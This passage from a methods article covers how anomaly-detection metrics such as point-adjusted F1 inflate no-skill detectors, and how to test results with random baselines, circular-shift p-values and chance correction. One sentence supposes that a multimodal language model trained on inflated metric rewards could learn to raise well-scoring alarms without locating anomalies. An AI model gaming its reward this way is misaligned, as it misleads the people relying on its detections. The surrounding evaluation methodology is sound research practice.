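| Full model | 0.857 | 0.799 | 0.929 | 0.351 | 0.678 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.868 | 0.799 | 0.948 | 0.357 | 0.703 |
| Spectral residual | 0.914 | 0.948 | 0.982 | 0.245 | 0.577 |

Random scores have a higher PA-F1 than the full model on all three benchmarks, although the difference is not statistically significant on MSL and SMAP. On MSL, plain F1 and the ROC area clearly distinguish random scores from the full model.

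Spectral residual has the highest PA-F1 on every benchmark, but by VUS-ROC it ranks last of six detectors on SMAP and PSM and second to last on MSL. Its VUS-ROC on SMAP is 0.515, close to what random scores would get. On these benchmarks, unlike on TSB-AD, its high PA-F1 seems to be mostly inflation.

The study also shows how point adjustment can hide a real difference. On MSL, the plain autoencoder beats the full model under VUS-ROC on 23 of 27 series, with averages of 0.679 and 0.652, so the causal graph makes detection slightly worse there. Under PA-F1, the plain autoencoder leads by only 0.011 on average, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

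Zhang and colleagues then calculated how much the full model gained over the plain autoencoder on each of 81 series from MSL and SMAP. The gains under PA-F1 and VUS-ROC had a correlation of only 0.02, but this is limited evidence that the two measures disagree about where the graph helps. The two detectors are very similar, and when the true differences are small, random variation can hide agreement even between two good measures. The gains under VUS-ROC were larger on series where the estimated graph was more reproducible (rank correlation 0.30), which supports VUS-ROC because this pattern would be expected if the graph matters. The corresponding correlation for PA-F1 was 0.04.

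Despite these findings, PA-F1 with a threshold chosen on the test labels remains the default metric in the study.

### What papers report now

Point adjustment was still common in 2024, when Liu and Paparrizos criticised several recent papers for using it. Some later work has dropped it. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) removed it and added four measures that need no threshold, citing the criticisms by Sarfraz and colleagues and by Liu and Paparrizos. *VETime* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) and *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* both use TSB-AD data and report VUS-PR, plain F1, affiliation F1 and a temporal F1 called F1-T.

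Software such as DeepOD and RealSeries offers the adjustment, and the TSB-AD library computes PA-F1 alongside nine other measures, so researchers can easily report adjusted scores or leave them out.

Affiliation F1 has become a common choice, including for detectors based on language models. *AnomSeer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a multimodal language model to find and explain anomalies in line plots. Its main comparison uses affiliation F1, which it calls "affinity F1". It also builds part of the training reward from common detection metrics. If any of those metrics were inflated, the model could learn to raise alarms that score well without locating anomalies.

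Random noise scores about 0.67 on Affiliation F1, and good and bad detectors score close together. On the univariate half of TSB-AD, the averages of all 32 detectors fall between 0.77 and 0.89. Anomaly Transformer has the lowest average, 0.77, which could easily look respectable on its own, but its ROC area on the same data is at chance level.

Inflated scores can also change the ranking of detectors that have skill. The detector in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* ranks first on the multivariate half of another benchmark, TAB, under all four range-aware measures, including VUS-PR, but only in the middle under affiliation F1. The paper attributes the lower rank to the detector's sharp peaks, because affiliation F1 favours detectors that flag broad regions.

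## How do you test a metric or a reported result against no-skill detectors?

Zhang and colleagues added one row for random scores to a results table, which was enough to show that PA-F1 couldn't separate their detector from random scores. Random scores require no training, so any author can add such a row, and a reviewer who has the labels can compute it without the detector's code. But the row can mislead, because its value depends on the kind of noise, the threshold rule and the number of attempts.

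Testing a metric takes three steps and needs only labels and noise. Testing a reported result takes up to four more steps, some of which need the detector's anomaly scores.

### 1. Run several kinds of no-skill detector

No single kind of noise finds every fault. Across the twelve metrics in Lyu's audit, white noise was the most effective no-skill detector under PA-F1 and affiliation F1, a constant score under one precision-recall measure, and random walks under the other nine. Five kinds expose most of the known faults:

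| No-skill detector | Fault it exposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on alarm | A floor that rises with prevalence | Plain F1 of 0.44 on PSM |
| White noise at many alarm rates | Too much credit for one lucky alarm | PA-F1 of 0.77 in the running example |
| Random bursts of alarms | Counting a long run of alarms as one prediction | A random 1,000-step burst touches an event 55% of the time in the running example, a single alarm 5% |
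| Alarms at regular intervals | Too much credit for blanket coverage | PA-F1 of 0.91 in the running example |
| Random walks | Lucky high scores when the anomaly score is smooth | ROC area above 0.9 in about one run in ten, on a series with one short anomaly |

The regular alarms in the table come every 100 steps, so they hit each 100-step segment exactly once and raise only 95 false alarms. Their PA-F1 is 0.91, higher than detector C's 0.87. White noise with the same 1% alarm rate misses 37% of the segments and scores 0.70.

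White noise should be tested at a range of alarm rates because its score can change a lot between them. In the running example, its average PA-F1 is 0.53 at an alarm rate of 0.5%, 0.77 at 2%, 0.68 at 5% and 0.17 at 50%. Testing only at 50% would make point adjustment look fairly safe. The rates should run from a few alarms per series up to 100%, with most of them at the low end.

Some datasets need an extra control. If anomalies tend to fall late in a series, for example, the control could be a detector that always flags the last few steps. Earthquake researchers have used a similar control. *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) describes a study that compared China's official predictions with several sets of random ones, some of which favoured places with more past earthquakes.

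The code also needs a test on cases with known answers. Before using real data, Lyu ran the software on artificial labels. Random scores got a ROC area of 0.496 and a PA-F1 of 0.891, and a perfect detector got a VUS-ROC of 0.994. If a perfect detector scores badly, the code may be faulty, and low scores for noise would not show that the metric works.

### 2. Treat the noise exactly like the detector

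Epilepsy researchers met the same problem in trying to predict seizures from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They count a seizure as predicted if an alarm comes shortly before it. Around 2000, several groups reported that they could predict seizures reliably, but later studies with stricter methods found performance far too low for clinical use, as Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009) recount in *Seizure prediction*.

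They recommend comparing a predictor with randomised copies of itself, called surrogates, that go through all the same steps as the original. For an anomaly detector, those steps include rescaling, smoothing, windowing, the threshold rule and any adjustment of the alarms. Any bias in the scoring then raises the scores of the original and the surrogates in the same way.

A threshold rule can prevent some random detectors from ever raising an alarm. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever its score is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Uniform random scores between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so the threshold is 1.37, which no score can reach. Gaussian noise does raise alarms under the same rule and can get a PA-F1 of 0.65. Shuffling the scores of the detector being tested avoids this problem, because the shuffled scores have the same distribution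 and therefore the same alarm rate at every threshold.

Smoothing the noise matters just as much, because it widens the range of scores that chance can produce. For a single 100-step anomaly in a long series, the ROC area of white noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, which rises to about 0.23 after a 100-step moving average. An area of 0.70 is therefore about seven standard deviations above chance for white noise, but less than one for smoothed noise. Smoothed noise is the fairer comparison for any detector that uses sliding windows.

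If the real detector gets its best threshold, each noise run should get its own best threshold too, from an equally fine search.

### 3. Report the spread, and count the attempts

Five random seeds are enough for a rough average but too few to show how often a random detector scores high by chance. With 100 runs, an evaluator can estimate a 5% rate of such scores to within about two percentage points, and with 1,000 runs to within about 0.7. The median and the 95th percentile are more useful than the mean alone.

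A single run of a detector should face single runs of noise. If the authors trained a detector with N seeds and published the best result, the noise should get N attempts as well. When one noise run reaches the published score with probability p, the best of N independent runs reaches it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 2% and N = 10, this is 18%. Different settings, window lengths and ways of rescaling the errors also count as attempts if the authors used the test score to choose among them.

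Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2006) built the same arithmetic into a chance level for seizure prediction in *Testing statistical significance of multivariate time series analysis techniques*. Their random predictor raises alarms at a constant average rate and has no memory. If it raises F false alarms per hour and a seizure must follow within a window of W hours, its probability of predicting any one seizure is

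P = 1 − e^(−FW)

The number of seizures a random predictor catches out of K follows a binomial distribution. With 0.3 false alarms per hour and a half-hour window, it has a 14% chance of catching any one seizure and only a 2% chance of catching at least three out of five.

But a researcher with six electrodes can form 15 pairs of them and report the pair that works best. If the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one catches three seizures out of five is 28%. Schelter and colleagues calculated that with five seizures and more than 44 electrodes, even a perfect result would not be significant. In one of their four patients, a real method predicted 60% of the seizures, no more than the random predictor's critical value.

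On a benchmark with many series, it is better to compare the detector with noise on each series than to compare two averages. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs of random scores on each series and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sign and relative size of each difference. The p-value for PA-F1 was 0.66 on the 27 MSL series and 0.067 on SMAP, though a high p-value doesn't prove that two detectors are equally good.

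### 4. Shift the detector's own score

To test a specific detector, an evaluator needs noise that resembles its output. Shuffling the detector's scores preserves their distribution but removes their smoothness, and *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) warns that this loss of smoothness inflates false positives. On a long series with one 100-step anomaly, about 45% of random walks would pass a shuffling test of ROC area at the 5% level, if a walk's area is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

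A circular shift keeps the smoothness. It moves the whole score along the series by some number of steps, and the part that runs off the end reappears at the start. The labels stay where they are. The new score has the same peaks, the same gaps between peaks and almost the same relation between neighbouring steps, but it no longer lines up with the anomalies. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the metric for the original score.
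2. Shift the score, repeat the threshold search, and compute the metric again.
3. Do this for many shifts, and count those that score at least as high as the original.
4. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shifts scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of shifts)

The 1s count the original, so p can never be 0. With 19 shifts the smallest value is 0.05, and with 999 it is 0.001. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026), which describes a method for finding links between time series, uses every possible shift, so its smallest p-value is one divided by the length of the series. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes time-shifting as a permutation test that allows only cyclic reorderings.

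Suppose detector C's 30 alarms sit in the middle of each segment it finds, with 35 unflagged steps on either side. Suppose also that the events are irregularly spaced and C's false alarms are far from any of them. Any shift of up to 35 steps in either direction leaves all 120 correct alarms inside their segments, so 70 of the 9,999 possible shifts score as high as the original. The p-value is 71/10,000, or about 0.007.

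The test gives the same result with plain F1 and PA-F1. Point adjustment also inflates the shifted scores, so the test can detect C's skill even with a metric that gives noise high scores. Detector A's PA-F1 is only 0.10 lower than C's, but A's p-value is equally likely to be high or low.

Trying every shift can be fast. At a fixed threshold, a shift doesn't change the number of alarms, so plain F1 depends only on how many alarms land on anomalous steps. The ROC area depends only on the sum of the anomalous steps' ranks. A fast Fourier transform can compute this count or sum for all shifts at once. PA-F1 has to be recomputed for each shift, but 999 shifts are usually enough.

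Seizure researchers have used several versions of this test. An early conference abstract, *Put your seizure prediction statistics to the test*, describes a predictor whose rather high score was well within the range of scores for randomised seizure times. *Measure profile surrogates* (Kreuz, Andrzejak and colleagues, 2004) randomises the predictor's output instead. More recently, *Addressing data limitations in seizure prediction through transfer learning* shifts the seizure times at random and counts the patients for whom the model beats chance.

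### 5. Check that the shift is fair

*fastC-GC and fastC-GC* points out that the p-value is valid only if a score with no skill would be equally likely to appear in any of the shifted positions. Even then, one short series with one anomaly gives little evidence.

On such a series, p is roughly the share of positions where the score would fit the anomaly as well as it does now. Suppose a detector raises one 600-step alarm centred on a 100-step anomaly in a series of 10,000 steps. Any shift of up to 250 steps in either direction still covers the anomaly, so p is 501/10,000, or about 0.05. A longer alarm would give a higher p-value, even if the detector had correctly found the anomaly. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) reports a similar limit for brain recordings, where windows shorter than a few minutes have too few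 independent shifts.

That paper also found that small shifts leave the signals partly aligned, which adds a second bump of high values to the null distribution. Leaving those shifts out makes p too small. Without the 70 small shifts, C's p-value would be 0.0001, but C's pattern of alarms would fit this well 71 times in 10,000 if placed on the series at random.

Shifts spaced evenly around the whole series are safer. Shifting C by multiples of 100 steps gives 99 shifts, none of which matches the original score, so p is 0.01.

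Joining the end of a series to its start can also create an artificial jump. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) avoids the join by comparing a segment of one series with shifted segments of the other, from N steps back to N steps forward. One of the two series must be stationary (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time). To be significant at the 5% level, the unshifted value must be in the top 0.05 × (N + 1) of the 2N + 1 values. With N = 19, it has to be the highest of 39. This threshold protects against false positives but gives the test half the power of the approximate version, which is valid only for large N.

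Testing on more series helps much more than using more shifts. If a no-skill detector's ROC area is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a detector needs an area of 0.95 to reach p = 0.05 on one series, but an average of only 0.53 on 250 independent series. To test an average, the evaluator shifts each series by its own random amount, averages the metric over the benchmark, and repeats the process.

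A score that **drifts** upward will be high during anomalies that happen to come late. In the extreme case, a detector uses the step number as its score and the anomaly is the last 100 of 10,000 steps. No shift does as well as the original, so p is 0.0001 even though the score doesn't depend on the signal.

*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect on simulated learning agents whose behaviour drifts during training. Over the full series, circular shifts gave 2,000 false positives out of 2,000 in one setting and 1,964 in another. Random permutation did no better over the full series, but its false positives fell to 61 and 239 on data from after the initial drift. Permuting only within blocks of training time also worked, because there was little drift within a block. For an anomaly detector, the equivalent is to shift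 the score within blocks, which leaves fewer possible shifts.

Daily cycles can distort a shift test. Suppose anomalies on a server mostly happen during office hours, and a detector's score follows the amount of traffic. Most shifts break the match between the two daily cycles, so the detector may look significant just because it tracks the time of day. Shifting by whole days preserves the match, but a two-week recording then has only 14 positions, including the original, so p can't go below 0.07. If the anomalies recur at the same hour every day, whole-day shifts also line up a good detector's alarms with other anomalies, which makes p too large.

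### 6. Don't make chance too easy to beat

A low p-value rules out only one model of chance, which may be a poor one. Andrzejak and colleagues showed this by simulating 100,000 patients with 15 seizures each. Their predictor used no information about coming seizures, but it raised no alarms for seven to ten hours after each one, much as a real predictor might while the brain recovers. It did significantly better than the formula for random alarms in almost 80% of patients, although the test was meant to have a 5% error rate.

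The formula assumes a constant alarm rate, but the predictor had long silences. Including them in its average rate understated how often alarms came shortly before the next seizure. Surrogates with the same silent period gave a much more accurate result, and the predictor beat all of them in only 4% of patients.

Even a predictor that met all the formula's assumptions beat it in up to 10.5% of patients when seizures were close together. These cases had too little data to estimate the false-alarm rate accurately.

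Some anomaly detectors could behave like the silent predictor. If a detector divides its errors by their recent spread, its scores may stay low for a while after a large anomaly. A circular shift would move those low-scoring periods away from the anomalies that caused them, so it wouldn't fully reproduce the detector's behaviour.

Luen and Stark found a similar fault in tests of earthquake predictions. They made up a simple rule that, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more anywhere in the world, predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. They then tested the rule with a common procedure, in which the evaluator keeps the predictions fixed and shuffles the times of the earthquakes.

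Of the 2,013 such earthquakes in 2000–2004, the rule correctly predicted 85, not counting any that followed a larger one nearby. The highest count in 1,000 shuffles was 48, so the p-value was below 0.001. The rule has little practical use because it misses about 95% of earthquakes. It passed the test because earthquakes cluster in time and shuffling removed that clustering.

They recommend keeping the real events fixed and comparing a prediction method with simple rules instead, just as a weather forecaster must at least beat the rule that tomorrow will be like today. For detectors that receive feedback from operators, the equivalent rule is to flag a step if the previous step was anomalous. In the running example, this rule has a plain F1 of 0.99 because it misses only the first step of each segment and raises one false alarm right after the segment ends.

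Most detectors have no access to earlier labels, so a better baseline for them is a one-line formula such as the size of the input. On SWaT, this baseline is much harder to beat than random scores.

In *Seizure forecasting*, Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues (2023) conclude that no single definition of chance is enough and recommend testing against several. They also advise simulating the chance level even when theory gives its value, such as 0.5 for the ROC area, because a simulation can reveal a hidden bias in the evaluation code.

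### 7. Rescale the score if it helps

A chance-corrected score puts the chance level at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

corrected score = (M − chance) / (1 − chance)

M is the detector's score under the metric. The correction comes from clustering research, where the Rand index measures how often two groupings of the same items agree on whether two items belong together. Random groupings agree on some pairs by chance, so the adjusted Rand index subtracts the expected agreement and divides by the difference between the maximum and expected agreement. Sylligardos and colleagues use the same principle in AutoVUS. *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Campos and colleagues, 2016) applied it to precision-based measures.

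If random alarms on 2% of steps represent chance in the running example, C's PA-F1 of 0.87 becomes 0.43, while its composite F1 of 0.83 becomes 0.81. But under PA-F1, the answer depends heavily on which no-skill detector represents chance:

| No-skill detector | Its PA-F1 | C's corrected PA-F1 | C's corrected composite F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on alarm | 0.095 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Random alarms on 2% of steps | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
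| White noise, best threshold for each run | about 0.84 | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| One alarm every 100 steps | 0.91 | −0.50 | 0.81 |

A corrected score therefore means little unless the author names the no-skill detector used to correct it. The third row is a fair comparison only if C's alarms also come from its best threshold. Composite F1 barely changes from row to row, which is good evidence that noise can't raise it much.

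The correction can't fix a metric that ranks detectors badly, because on a single dataset every score goes through the same formula and the order stays the same. When the chance score is close to 1, the formula also magnifies small differences. On SWaT, random scores get a PA-F1 of 0.969 and the raw-input baseline gets 0.873, so the baseline's corrected score is −3.1.

The correction doesn't account for luck either. A ROC area of 0.70 becomes 0.40 after correction, but on a series with one short anomaly, about three in ten random walks could score as high, so you still need the p-value or the spread of the noise scores.

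### A checklist for authors and reviewers

Authors can report the following in a few lines and one extra table row:

- the prevalence, the number of events and their typical length in the exact copy of the data they used
- the threshold rule, any smoothing or adjustment, and whether scores are averages over series or come from the pooled data
- the always-on score and the highest average among the other no-skill detectors, with its alarm rate
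- the number of seeds and settings they tried, and the typical result as well as the best
- the score of a one-line detector that uses the signal
- for a claim about one detector, the p-value from a shift test and the set of shifts behind it

Reviewers can check some of this without any code. The prevalence γ gives the floor for plain F1, 2γ/(1 + γ). Prevalence and segment length together give a good estimate of the F1 that random alarms get under point adjustment. If a paper's headline score is close to either figure, the reviewer can ask for the anomaly scores.

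Several errors can spoil the test, and most of them make a detector look better than it is:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Testing noise at only one alarm rate | Can hide inflation |
| Searching for the best threshold for the detector but not for the noise | Makes the detector look better |
| Comparing the best of many training runs with average noise | Makes the detector look better |
| Comparing an average over series with a score from pooled data | Can favour either side |
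| Shuffling a smooth score step by step | Makes p too small |
| Keeping the original best threshold after each shift | Makes p too small |
| Leaving out small shifts | Makes p too small |
| Ignoring drift or a daily cycle | Usually makes p too small |
| Shifting by a period at which anomalies recur | Makes p too large |
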